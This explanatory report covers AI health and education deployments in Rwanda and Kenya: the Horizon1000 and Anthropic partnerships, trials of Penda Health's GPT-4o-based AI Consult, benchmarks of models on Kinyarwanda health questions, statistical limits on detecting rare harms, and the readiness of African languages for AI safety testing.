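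An error early in this chain can affect the patient's treatment. Suppose a woman with a fever mentions in Kinyarwanda that she is pregnant, and the application leaves this out of its summary. The summary will look complete, so the nurse may not ask about pregnancy, even though the choice of malaria drug may depend on it. A medical exam in English would not reveal this risk, because the model may correctly identify the drugs that are unsafe in pregnancy and still omit the pregnancy from the summary. Testers would have to run the whole chain with Kinyarwanda speakers and compare what the patient said with what reached the nurse.

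Gates wrote in his launch post, *Expanding access to health care through AI*, that the tools "will support health workers, not replace them". That is a fair description of summaries and transcripts, but the post also lists people's homes among the places where the tools will go, and the description doesn't fit a patient at home who asks the application about a swollen leg. Testing should be strictest for home use, because no health worker sees the answer before the patient acts on it.

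Ingabire's priority is a tool for Rwanda's community health workers, who give basic care in villages. She said there are more than 60,000 of them and that about 70% of the cases they handle are malaria. allAfrica's *How Digital Health Is Helping Reduce Maternal Deaths* reports that over 54,000 carry smartphones with an electronic record system, and that Yvan Butera, the minister of state for health, can see stock shortages and clusters of fever across the country from his office. The ministry could use the same system to collect reports of bad AI advice.

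None of the launch statements names a language. The obvious one is Kinyarwanda, which about 75% of the population speaks, according to the Associated Press's *Rwanda to test AI-powered technology in clinics*. Audace Niyonkuru, who runs the Rwandan AI and open-data company Digital Umuganda, told the Associated Press that tools that don't work in Kinyarwanda "would pose a serious barrier to effective care". Work on the problem was apparently still under way six months later, in July 2026, when Gates said that institutions such as the University of Global Health Equity, in Butaro, would help make sure that AI tools understand local languages (allAfrica, *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap*, 2026).

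### What the published terms leave out

| | Chidi and teacher training | Anthropic memorandum | Horizon1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Tutoring, lesson planning, office work | Coding, teaching, unspecified health work | Intake, triage, referrals, records, medical information |
| Users | Students, teachers, civil servants | Developers, teachers, public servants, health ministry | Health workers and patients |
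| Languages | None named | None named | "Local languages" |
| Testing | Promise to measure improvements | Nothing | Promise to judge success by better care |
| Monitoring | Working group records lessons | Nothing | Nothing |
| Incident reporting | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Who sees results | Working group, with no promise to publish | Nothing | Promise of "learning openly" |

The published terms do not describe any testing in Kinyarwanda, and none of the announcements refers to Rwanda's national AI ethics guidelines. The signed agreements may contain more than the announcements do. Both companies also test their models before release, and they presumably watch for misuse in Rwanda as they do elsewhere.

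The empty row for incident reporting is probably the most serious gap. If 50 clinics each used the tool in 40 consultations a day and 1% of its answers were dangerously wrong, the programme would produce 20 dangerous answers a day, but each clinic would get only one every two or three days. A nurse who caught one would probably correct it and move on. Only someone collecting reports from all 50 clinics could see that, say, half the errors involved the weights of small children, and tell OpenAI to fix the problem.

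Gates Foundation's *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led Research to Guide the Use of AI* (2026) announced $60 million from the foundation, Wellcome and the Novo Nordisk Foundation for locally led evaluations of AI health tools. This is more than the total committed to Horizon1000, although it has to cover poorer countries on several continents. The call for proposals, EVAH's *Evaluating AI-Enabled Decision Support Tools for Frontline Workers*, is for tools that community and primary health workers use. The Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab and the African Population and Health Research Center, both research organisations, help run it.

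A Horizon1000 tool for malaria could fit that description well. However, the first call is for mature tools, and the funders announced the scheme separately from Horizon1000, so neither OpenAI nor any Rwandan clinic is obliged to take part. The Gates Foundation would also be paying for both the rollout and some of the research into whether it worked. Publishing the study plans in advance and letting the other two charities choose the evaluators would each help with that conflict of interest.

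### What had happened by late 2026

*ALX, Anthropic and Rwanda Report First-Year Results of AI Learning Partnership* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that about 22,900 of more than 200,000 students, or roughly one in nine, had used Chidi. In the first group of 146 teachers, 85% (about 124) finished the course, which is planned for up to 2,000 educators.

The results include no data on learning, so they don't yet show the measurable improvements that Nsengimana promised to look for. Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation and its partners could measure learning fairly cheaply by giving Chidi to half of the classes on a university course, having the other half wait a term, and comparing exam marks. In ALX's early numbers, nine out of ten users reported a good experience in the first weeks, but that isn't evidence of learning, because students may well enjoy a tutor that teaches them little.

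Horizon1000 consists mostly of plans. The Associated Press reported in January that Rwanda would test the technology in more than 50 clinics, about a twentieth of the programme's goal for the continent. When Gates visited in July, allAfrica's *Bill Gates in Rwanda to Explore Health, AI Progress* (2026) repeated the target of 1,000 clinics by 2028 but did not give the number of clinics reached or name any tool in use. Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria are supposed to follow Rwanda. South Africa has since withdrawn its draft AI policy, so the programme could reach clinics there before the government decides who oversees such tools.

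None of these accounts mentions a harmful answer or a failed tool, but that is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong, because there is no public way to report such problems.

The benefit will also be hard to measure because Rwandan health care is already improving quickly. Butera said that maternal deaths had fallen by 30% in two years, which he credited to electronic records, ultrasound and remote support from specialists. He wants another 30% reduction within a year. If Horizon1000 reaches maternity clinics during that year and deaths fall as he hopes, a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute to the AI a decline that was already under way. The programme needs similar clinics that get the tools later, for comparison, and the launch statements don't mention any.

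### The case for moving fast

Gates's main argument is that sub-Saharan Africa lacks nearly six million health workers and that no realistic amount of hiring can close the gap soon. He also cites a World Health Organization estimate that poor-quality care contributes to six to eight million deaths a year in low- and middle-income countries. At the University of Global Health Equity in July, he added that, left to the market, AI would go to rich countries first, and "that would be a great injustice".

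Aid is falling as well. Reuters' *Bill Gates and OpenAI launch Ksh.6B AI health initiative for Africa* (2026) describes the programme as partly a way to soften the cuts. Adegoke's *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* (2026) notes that the programme began about a year after the Trump administration shut down USAID, the American aid agency, and that nobody has yet tested whether AI can make up for the lost money.

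Peter Sands, who heads the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, gave the example of tuberculosis screening. His organisation has spent $170 million over four years on AI that screens people for the disease, including in camps in Chad for Sudanese refugees. The camps had no radiologists to read the scans, so the alternative to the AI was no screening.

This is a strong argument for tuberculosis screening in Chad, but it applies only partly to a chatbot in Rwanda. A screening tool answers one question, and a laboratory can check the answer with a sputum test. The Horizon1000 tools would answer thousands of different questions, and nobody will check most of the answers. Rwanda's clinics also have staff, so the tool there has to improve on what a nurse or community health worker already does, which is harder than improving on nothing.

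The size of Rwanda's health worker shortage is uncertain. Gates wrote that the country has one health worker per 1,000 people, against a recommended four, and would need 180 years to close the gap at the current pace. In the same week, Ingabire said that Rwanda had almost reached its goal of quadrupling the health workforce, about two years into a four-year plan. They probably can't both be right about the pace. Gates may have used older data, or Ingabire may have counted people still in training. If she is closer to the truth, Rwanda has time for a few months of testing, and the case for urgency is stronger in its neighbours.

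Gates and Sands both expect poorer countries to adopt medical AI faster than rich ones. Sands attributed this partly to light regulation and the absence of workers who fear for their jobs. But light regulation speeds adoption mainly because suppliers don't have to prove that their tools work. Sands was more cautious about the practical side. Many clinics lack internet access and some lack electricity, and he warned against "a whole bunch of tools needing a problem to fix".

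### Dependence

*Anthropic is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda's Government* (Sofi, 2026) is the fullest criticism of the Anthropic memorandum. Sofi argues that although the memorandum is not legally binding, the dependence it creates will be hard to undo. Developers learn their work on Claude Code, with credits that Anthropic provides, and ministries build their routines around one company's model. Anthropic could then raise its prices, retire the model or change how it handles data, and nobody would have clear standing to object.

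No parliament, regulator or civil society group had to review the deal before the parties signed it, because no rule anywhere requires such a review for commercial AI partnerships. Sofi contrasts this with clinical trials, where an ethics board protects patients who have no say in the contract. The comparison also applies to Horizon1000. OpenAI calls it a pilot, and patients in those 50 clinics will be part of a test whether or not anyone has asked for their consent.

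Sofi thinks the Rwandan government is making "a calculated bet" that early partnerships will attract more investment, rather than being naive, and he expects real benefits for health workers and students. He does not accuse Anthropic of bad faith, but he wants disclosure rules for companies that work inside health and education systems, standard terms for pricing and model retirement, and some outside review.

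His title overstates the evidence, however. A month after the signing, the published plans consisted of licences, training and credits, and no tool had yet been named for the health work. He also compares the deal to Huawei's role in Africa, where it built about 70% of the 4G network, but a developer can switch from Claude Code to a rival product in an afternoon, whereas replacing thousands of phone masts takes years and a great deal of money. Rwanda is also working with OpenAI, so it already has a second supplier.

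Switching suppliers gets much harder once a model is giving medical advice, because the ministry would have to find out whether the new model is as safe as the old one. This would be manageable if the ministry owned a set of Kinyarwanda questions from real consultations, which it could run on any company's model within days. Without such a test, Rwanda has to rely on its current supplier to tell it whether switching is safe.

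### Similar agreements elsewhere

The Gates Foundation pledged up to $7.5 million over three years for an AI Scaling Hub in Rwanda, according to allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026). It agreed on a hub of the same size with Nigeria in June 2025 (Nairametrics, 2026). The Rwandan hub is meant to get a handful of AI uses past the pilot stage, where Ingabire says many countries get stuck. The foundation also has a $200 million partnership with Anthropic, so it now works with both of Rwanda's suppliers.

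Kenya signed a Joint Declaration with Anthropic in September 2026. Nyambura reports in *Kenya signs AI deal with Claude to boost public-sector skills* that it covers AI skills, research, safety and public-sector uses. Whitehead (2026) notes in *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* that Kenya signed days after Anthropic had named the country in its threat report on misuse of its models. Kenyan officials therefore have a recent case to raise when they ask Anthropic how quickly it would tell them about future cases.

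## Health studies in Kenya and Rwanda

Clinics in Nairobi have run OpenAI's GPT-4o in the background of tens of thousands of consultations, and researchers have measured its effect on medical errors and patients. In Rwanda, researchers put questions from village health workers to five models and compared the answers with those of local clinicians. These studies are much closer to real use than an exam in English, but they are too small to rule out rare harms, and the models they tested are already old.

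### How AI Consult works

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years, spend a year as interns and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. Penda built an assistant called AI Consult on GPT-4o to check the officers' work. The first version, from February 2024, gave advice only when officers pressed a button, which they did in about 60% of visits. In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with automatic checks.

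Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe the new version in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. The officer enters the patient's complaint, findings, tests, diagnosis and drugs into an electronic record. Each time she leaves a field, the software sends GPT-4o everything she has typed so far, with a prompt containing Penda's protocols and a summary of clinical guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that she can open or ignore. Red opens a window that she must acknowledge before continuing, though she can keep her original decision.

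Penda had to adjust the timing of the checks and the thresholds for alerts. It first planned to run the checks when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda also relaxed the rule for red alerts about missing patient history because they came up too often, but it kept the red alert for missing vital signs. After the launch, simultaneous requests made the checks too slow to be useful until engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Testing GPT-4o on its own would not have revealed any of these problems.

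### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics, so 57 officers had the tool and 49 did not. For officers without it, the software still ran and logged the alerts it would have shown. The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579, and only 20,589 of those had AI Consult.

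OpenAI recruited 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, to grade the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits. The doctors did not know which officers had used the tool. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. These are the results from March onwards, after a month for the officers to get used to the tool:

| Part of the visit | Fall in errors with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error | Implied error rate without it |
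|---|---|---|---|
| History | 31.8% | 11.3 | about 28% |
| Tests | 10.3% | 27.8 | about 35% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 18.1 | about 35% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 13.9 | about 57% |

The last column follows from the other two. Avoiding one treatment error in every 13.9 visits is a fall of 7.2 percentage points. If that is 12.7% of the original rate, the original rate was about 57%. The doctors therefore found a treatment error in roughly half the visits even with AI Consult.

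The tool's effect also depended on management. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could have been chance, and officers were leaving many red alerts unresolved. Penda then coached the officers and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, but stayed at 40% among officers who could not see the alerts. A clinic that installed the same software without the coaching might benefit much less.

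Because the doctors graded notes, some of the improvement may be better writing rather than better care. By the end of the study, officers with AI Consult were writing about 600 characters per visit, against 490 for the others. An officer who listens to a child's chest but doesn't write it down gets a lower mark than one who does. The largest effect was on history-taking, which fits this explanation. But the doctors also found fewer wrong prescriptions, which longer notes would not explain as easily.

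The doctors often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, pairs grading the same visit scored between 0.22 and 0.29 on whether there was an error. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also graded the visits, and its grades showed a much larger fall in treatment errors, 21.5%. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because the officers had already revised their notes to pass one language model's checks before another model graded them. If so, LLM judges in clinics may favour notes that a similar model helped to write.

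Penda also phoned patients eight days after the visit, and about 39% answered. Of those treated by officers with AI Consult, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Whether patients looked for treatment elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who had received inappropriate drugs were less likely to do so (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), presumably because patients given an unnecessary antibiotic were satisfied with their visit.

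OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and employed seven of its 18 authors. A Kenyan ethics committee and several Kenyan authorities approved the work. Random assignment and blind grading limit how far OpenAI's involvement could have biased the results, but the company, which sells the model, also chose the graders.

### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a more independent test that followed almost at once. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients in Penda's 16 clinics between April and July 2025, and randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and the health nonprofit PATH sponsored it. Agweyu and colleagues disclose that two members of the team hold stock options in Penda and that OpenAI gave Penda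 computing credits and technical advice, but the company had no part in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a harmful prescription. Two doctors from a panel of six family doctors registered in Kenya judged each reported case without knowing the patient's group, and a third decided if they could not agree.

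Failures occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. The Pipeline clinic, for example, had 585 patients in the control group and 90 in the AI group, while Kawangware had 24 and 329. The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but press accounts of a "23% decrease" can suggest that fewer patients in the AI group had failures, when slightly more did.

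The trial therefore found no clear benefit to patients, although it could have detected only a very large one. The team had planned it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a 13% fall in failures, the same as the fall in treatment errors in the earlier study, would take roughly 130,000 patients under the trial's planning assumptions. Bilal Mateen, who worked on the trial and is chief AI officer at PATH, gives a similar figure of about 139,000 in WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

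Some benefits would not show up within 14 days. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told WEMU about a four-month-old boy with what she took to be a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high, and she heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent the boy home, his cold would probably have cleared up and the visit would have counted as a success in the trial.

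The trial's results on the quality of the notes were consistent with the earlier study's. The Kenyan doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, and officers with AI Consult had 74% higher odds of a better rating for diagnosis and 71% higher odds for the treatment plan. Patients in the AI group spent 15 cents less on antibiotics, while the model cost 4 cents per patient. But the trial found no difference in whether feverish patients got the right antibiotics, or in the treatment of high blood pressure and child malnutrition.

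Together, the studies give good evidence that AI Consult improves what officers write down, fairly good evidence that it improves some decisions, and no firm evidence that patients recover better. In primary care, graded errors should far outnumber failures, because most patients get better whatever the officer prescribes. Graders found treatment errors in about half of visits, but failures occurred in only about 2%, so the great majority of graded errors had no visible effect within two weeks.

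All of this happened at a private urban company with laboratories, regular training and a good record system. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that a clinic with lower standards might gain more from the same tool because it has more errors to prevent. It might also gain less, since an alert about a missing blood test is useless without a laboratory. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, 2026) describes early-stage testing of a different assistant in two public facilities in Kenya.

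### When the advice is wrong

Penda's quality team had audited 100 cases from the first version of AI Consult and rated none of the answers as unsafe, though one case had too little documentation to judge. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had a panel of outside Kenyan doctors review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 that used the same version. The panel found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%) and rated 37 of those as major safety concerns. The model misread "FGC", which officers use for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

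Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If 7.8% of answers were harmful, the probability of finding none in 99 would be about 1 in 3,000. If only the 2.5% with major concerns counted, it would be about 8%. Most likely Penda's team counted only serious problems, or judged its own product more leniently. Either way, the rate of "unsafe" answers depends heavily on who grades them, so a buyer should ask for the grading instructions along with the score.

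Agweyu and colleagues calculate that the officers followed 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58%) in full or in part, but only 22% of the helpful ones. When the team went back over the major concerns, they found that most were omissions, in which the model had endorsed a wrong test or treatment already in the officer's notes. An officer who changed nothing in such a case would count as having followed harmful advice. The figures are therefore better evidence that officers tend to stick with their first decision than that they prefer bad advice. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed by the advice.

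The newer version did better, though the two reviews are not directly comparable. In the trial, the Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts, rating 918 as mostly or definitely safe and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers completely ignored the advice in 232 cases.

### How rare a harm these studies could miss

In the 2025 study, Penda staff filed 12 patient safety reports, and none involved advice that had caused harm. In the trial, reviewers linked none of 33 serious events, including six deaths, to AI Consult. A harm that happens once in 10,000 visits could still easily be absent from studies of this size.

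After n visits with no serious harm, one can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious harm is below 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no serious harm in n visits is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Setting this to 5% gives np = ln 20, or about 3.

| Evidence | Visits without a known harm | Highest plausible rate | Harms a year at Penda's 400,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
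| The 2025 study, as often quoted | 40,000 | 1 in 13,000 | 30 |
| The 2025 study, only visits with AI Consult | 20,589 | 1 in 6,900 | 58 |
| The trial, only patients with AI Consult | 4,693 | 1 in 1,600 | 256 |

These are upper limits, and the real numbers may well be zero. Only the lower two rows are valid, because visits in which the officer never saw the advice aren't evidence that the advice is safe. To bring the limit down to 1 in 100,000, Penda would need 300,000 clean visits, which is about nine months of visits from all its patients.

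The rule also assumes that somebody notices every harm. Penda's staff filed about one safety report for every 3,300 visits, while doctors reviewing the notes found errors in a large share of the notes they read. If staff caught only one serious harm in ten, the limit for the 2025 study would rise from 1 in 6,900 to about 1 in 690. The trial followed up its patients far more carefully, but it excluded anyone who needed immediate emergency care, for whom bad advice is most dangerous.

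A tool can also fail if its alerts don't reach the officer in time. Two patients in the safety reports died, one in each group, and AI Consult had produced red alerts for both. One was a young adult with chest pain, whose officer was in the group without the tool and could not see the alerts. The other was an infant with low blood oxygen, seen in the first weeks, when red alerts did not appear reliably. Nobody knows whether the infant's officer saw them.

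No regulator requires Penda to keep monitoring AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues note that Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board, which regulates medical devices, decided that the tool fell outside its scope. The trial's safety board could recommend stopping the trial, but its oversight ended when the trial did.

### Rwandan health workers' questions

The Kenyan studies tested typed clinical notes, and the published examples are in English. Rwanda's community health workers speak to their patients in Kinyarwanda. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked 101 of these workers in four districts to record questions based on typical cases. The team included Digital Umuganda, which built the recording app, along with PATH and the government's Rwanda Biomedical Centre.

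The health workers sent in 7,143 spoken questions. Nurses rejected 1,534 that were unclear or incomplete, which left 5,609. Software turned the recordings into text, and linguists corrected the text and its English translation. Five models and 20 Rwandan clinicians (14 general practitioners and six senior nurses) then answered. Six senior doctors graded the answers to 506 questions, 401 in English and 105 in Kinyarwanda, on 11 criteria such as omissions, possible harm and fit with local conditions.

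In English, Google's Gemini-2 averaged 4.56 out of 5, OpenAI's GPT-4o 4.53 and o3-mini 4.49. DeepSeek R1 averaged 4.16 and Meditron-70B, an open medical model, 3.99. In Kinyarwanda, the first four models scored 0.15 points lower on average, and Meditron's answers were unusable. All the models that could answer beat the clinicians in both languages. Gemini-2 scored 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners on average.

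That result is striking, especially for a low-resource language, but the comparison favors the models. The clinicians wrote short answers and probably lost points for omissions, while the graders seemed to like the models' long, structured answers. The clinicians also received a fixed fee per answer, which rewards brevity. A health worker treating a sick child might prefer three correct sentences to a full page. Still, the general practitioners scored below Gemini-2 on all 11 criteria, so brevity is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

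The small average loss in Kinyarwanda could also hide dangerous answers. An average drop of 0.15 could result from every answer being slightly worse, or from one answer in 20 dropping by three points while the rest stayed as good as before. The 105 questions are too few to measure reliably how often such large drops occur. Even if the graders had found no dangerous answers, the 3/n rule would allow a true rate of up to 1 in 35.

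The models received transcripts that linguists had already corrected. The health workers who made the recordings had learned in a workshop to give complete information and to record in a quiet place. In a village, a phone would have to transcribe a worried mother's description over the noise of other children, and nobody would correct the text. The choice of translation software also appears to matter a lot. Linguists made no changes to 21% of the translations by Digital Umuganda's own tool (586 of 2,784) and 96% of the remaining translations, which were by GPT-4o (2,711 of 2,825).

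A follow-up study in Rwanda, described in *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, should come closer to those conditions because it will use audio from real consultations between health workers and patients.

An answer from one of the models cost about a third of a cent in English and 0.44 cents in Kinyarwanda, compared with $3.80 from a nurse and $5.43 from a general practitioner. Kinyarwanda cost more because the models split its words into more tokens, the pieces of text that companies charge for. Grading the answers cost far more than generating them, as each senior doctor received $9.17 per question. Rutunda and colleagues estimate that if each of Rwanda's community health workers asked one question per working day, grading every answer would cost more than $13 million a year, even at a tenth of that fee.

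Grading a random sample of 500 answers a month, instead of every answer, would cost about $55,000 a year at the full fee and would catch common problems but not rare ones. LLM judges would be cheaper still, and *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* compares them with the human graders on the same Rwandan answers.

Rwanda now has much of the test set it would need to compare suppliers before switching models. Digital Umuganda and its partners gave the full dataset to the Rwanda Biomedical Centre, which keeps it in a secure system and shares it on request. The graded subset is public, so future models may be trained on it and get inflated scores. The ministry could use the unpublished questions, which don't have that problem, to test whatever model Horizon1000 brings to its clinics.

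### Old models

Developers have since improved on every model tested in these studies. The trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o and enrolled its last patient in July 2025. GPT-5 came out the next month, and the trial's results appeared in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues call their findings "a temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability". Newer benchmarks have the same problem. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, tested five newer models on 507 Kenyan cases, including the models GPT-4.1 and o3, which were both already in use a year before the paper came out.

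AI Consult is still in use, and Penda designed it to make switching models easy. None of the published studies reports which model it runs on now. A newer model is probably better on average, but it would have no record of harm-free visits. Penda could reduce this risk by running the new model in the background, as it did for the control group in 2025, and comparing its alerts with the old model's before any officer sees them. This would take weeks, while a trial takes a year.

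### Who pays for independent tests

The largest new source of money is Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH), the $60 million scheme that the Gates Foundation and two other charities fund. Citizen Digital's *APHRC joins Ksh.7.7B global initiative to strengthen AI in health across Africa* reports that the scheme started on 20 February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. It will run for three years. According to Wellcome's *EVAH*, all findings will be free to read online.

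The first call offers two kinds of grant. One provides up to $1 million for a study of three to 12 months on the safety and use of tools that are new to clinics, and on how well they fit daily work. The other provides up to $3 million for a study of 12 to 24 months on how mature tools affect health outcomes. The lead applicant must be based in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia, and at least 80% of the money must go to organisations there. These rules should help build testing teams that African governments could later hire.

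The budget is small for the task. If every grant were the maximum $3 million, the $60 million would fund 20 studies for three regions. Mateen thinks a trial of AI Consult would need 139,000 patients, and one such grant would cover that only if the trial cost less than $22 per patient, including follow-up calls. The timing is also tight. EVAH expected to notify applicants in June 2026, so a two-year study that started late that year would end in late 2028, by which time Horizon1000 is supposed to have reached all 1,000 clinics.

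The first call also excludes tools that patients use directly, such as PROMPTS, a free text-message service from the Kenyan organisation Jacaranda Health that answers pregnant women and new mothers in English, Swahili and Sheng. WVIA's *To prevent deaths in childbirth* (2026) reports that the service gets 15,000 questions a day from patients of public clinics in 24 counties. The system flags about 7% as possibly urgent and passes them to a nurse. The dangerous mistakes would be among the other 93%, for example a message in Sheng about bleeding that the system classifies as routine.

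Jacaranda could measure how often its system misses emergencies without running a trial. If nurses read 30,000 unflagged messages and found no emergencies, the 3/n rule would give 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 unflagged messages is a missed emergency. PROMPTS collects that many messages in a little over two days. At a minute per message, reading them would take 500 hours, or about three months of one nurse's time. Jacaranda has since built versions in Twi and Hausa for other countries, and each would need its own sample of 30,000 messages.

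## Which African languages the models and benchmarks cover

Africa has more than 2,000 languages, and researchers have good test material for only a few dozen of them. In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) assess which African languages a safety benchmark should include first. The four researchers work with the research community Masakhane and had support from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. They rate 15 languages "fully ready", 10 "mostly ready" and 33 "emerging", and say all the others need "foundational support".

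A language is "ready" here if it has enough material for someone to build a good safety test in it. Kinyarwanda is fully ready, so Rwanda's health ministry and its suppliers have little excuse for not testing how models behave in it. The report contains no safety scores, so the ministry can't conclude from the label that any model behaves well in Kinyarwanda.

### How the ranking works

Azime and colleagues started from FLORES-200, a machine-translation benchmark that covers 200 languages, 57 of them African. They put the African languages outside it, about 97% of the continent's total, in the bottom category because without a shared benchmark nobody can compare a model's results in those languages with its results in others. The one exception was Nigerian Pidgin, which according to their source has more speakers than any other language in Africa. They then compared the remaining 58 languages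 on text, translation quality, number of speakers and national policy.

The main source for text was FineWeb2, a public collection of web pages for training multilingual models. It has more than 4 billion non-English documents, including 605 million in Russian and 332 million in French. African languages together make up less than 0.5% of these, or at most about 23 million documents, so French alone has at least 14 times as many. Wikipedia has 341 active language editions, 53 of them African. Those 53 together hold less than 5% of all articles, while German alone has 4.6%. Among African languages, Moroccan Arabic has the most text in FineWeb2 and Egyptian Arabic has the most on Wikipedia, with Afrikaans second in both.

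Azime and colleagues measured how well Google's Gemini translated from English or French into each language. The score, chrF++, compares the model's translation with a human one by counting the short runs of letters and words that they share. They also looked at simpler tasks, such as sorting texts by topic, but gave priority to translation because it requires a model to write the language as well as understand it. Translation quality also matters for safety work, because the cheapest way to make a safety test in a new language is to machine-translate English prompts. If the harmful requests come out garbled, the test measures very little.

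*Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) gives some support to this choice. Across 14 models and nine benchmarks, translation quality was a good indicator of how well a model did on other tasks. But this finding is about ability, and a model that translates well into Yoruba might still answer a dangerous request in Yoruba.

The number of speakers is a rough measure of a language's importance to society. A language meets the policy criterion if people speak it in at least one country with a national AI policy.

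| Category | Languages |
|---|---|
| Fully ready (15) | Afrikaans, Amharic, Egyptian Arabic, Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Nigerian Pidgin, Northern Sotho, Nyanja, Shona, Somali, Southern Sotho, Swahili, Yoruba, Zulu |
| Mostly ready (10) | Bemba, Rundi, Swati, Tsonga, Tswana, Tumbuka, Tunisian Arabic, Twi, West Central Oromo, Xhosa |
| Emerging (33) | Among them Akan, Bambara, Dyula, Ewe, Ganda, Kamba, Kikuyu, Lingala, Luo, Moroccan Arabic, Tigrinya, Wolof |
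| Foundational support needed | All African languages outside FLORES-200 except Nigerian Pidgin |

Azime and colleagues give no weights, cut-offs or table of scores for the 58 languages, so readers can see a language's category but can't work out exactly why it was placed there or what would move it up.

The ranking also depends heavily on one dataset. FLORES-200 determined which languages were eligible and supplied the translation scores, and the report's tests of topic classification and reading comprehension reuse its sentences. A bad translation in FLORES can therefore distort several results. This seems to have happened with Yoruba. Gemini's translation score for it was about as low as for Wolof, and Azime and colleagues attribute this to known faults in FLORES. Yoruba is still classed as fully ready, while Wolof is classed as emerging.

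Some entries are not separate languages. Kanuri and Tamasheq each appear twice, once for each of two scripts. Linguists usually treat Twi as a variety of Akan, but Twi is rated "mostly ready" and Akan "emerging". The team warns that the result depends heavily on how datasets label languages. A Ghanaian health programme should probably treat Twi and Akan as one language and pool the material.

Even so, a government can use the table to see where a testing plan will be hard to carry out. Of South Africa's 12 official languages, four besides English are fully ready and four are mostly ready. For the other three, isiNdebele, Tshivenda and South African Sign Language, an auditor would have to build nearly everything from scratch. Zimbabwe could test a chatbot in Shona with existing material but would struggle in Ndebele. In Kenya, Swahili is fully ready, but Sheng, which some mothers use to write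 to Jacaranda Health's text service, is in the bottom category.

None of the four factors measures speech, and a language can have plenty of text but still have poor speech recognition. Rwanda's community health workers recorded spoken questions, and many people who find typing difficult would do the same.

### Kinyarwanda, Wolof and Ganda

Three of the languages show how the factors combine. Ganda, which its speakers call Luganda, is the most widely spoken language in Uganda.

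| | Kinyarwanda | Wolof | Ganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main country | Rwanda | Senegal | Uganda |
| In FLORES-200 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Topic classification with Gemini 2.0 | Close to English | Among the three lowest of 14 languages | Among the three lowest of 14 languages |
| Country with a policy in the report's count | Yes | Yes | No |
| Category | Fully ready | Emerging | Emerging |

Kinyarwanda does well throughout, which fits graders' finding that models' answers to Rwandan health workers' questions were only slightly worse in Kinyarwanda than in English. Wolof meets the policy criterion because Senegal adopted a national AI strategy in 2023, but this evidently didn't make up for its weak results. Ganda, which doesn't meet that criterion, did about as badly and ended up in the same category.

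The comparison suggests that text and translation matter more than policy. If so, Luganda's position probably won't change when Uganda finishes the strategy it is drafting. Better Luganda text or a better model would help more.

Moroccan Arabic has more text in FineWeb2 than any other African language, but it is rated only emerging, while Tunisian Arabic is rated mostly ready. By the report's count, Tunisia has an AI policy, while Morocco was still writing one. The policy criterion may explain the difference in ratings, or Gemini may translate better into Tunisian Arabic. Nobody outside the team can tell which without the scores for each language.

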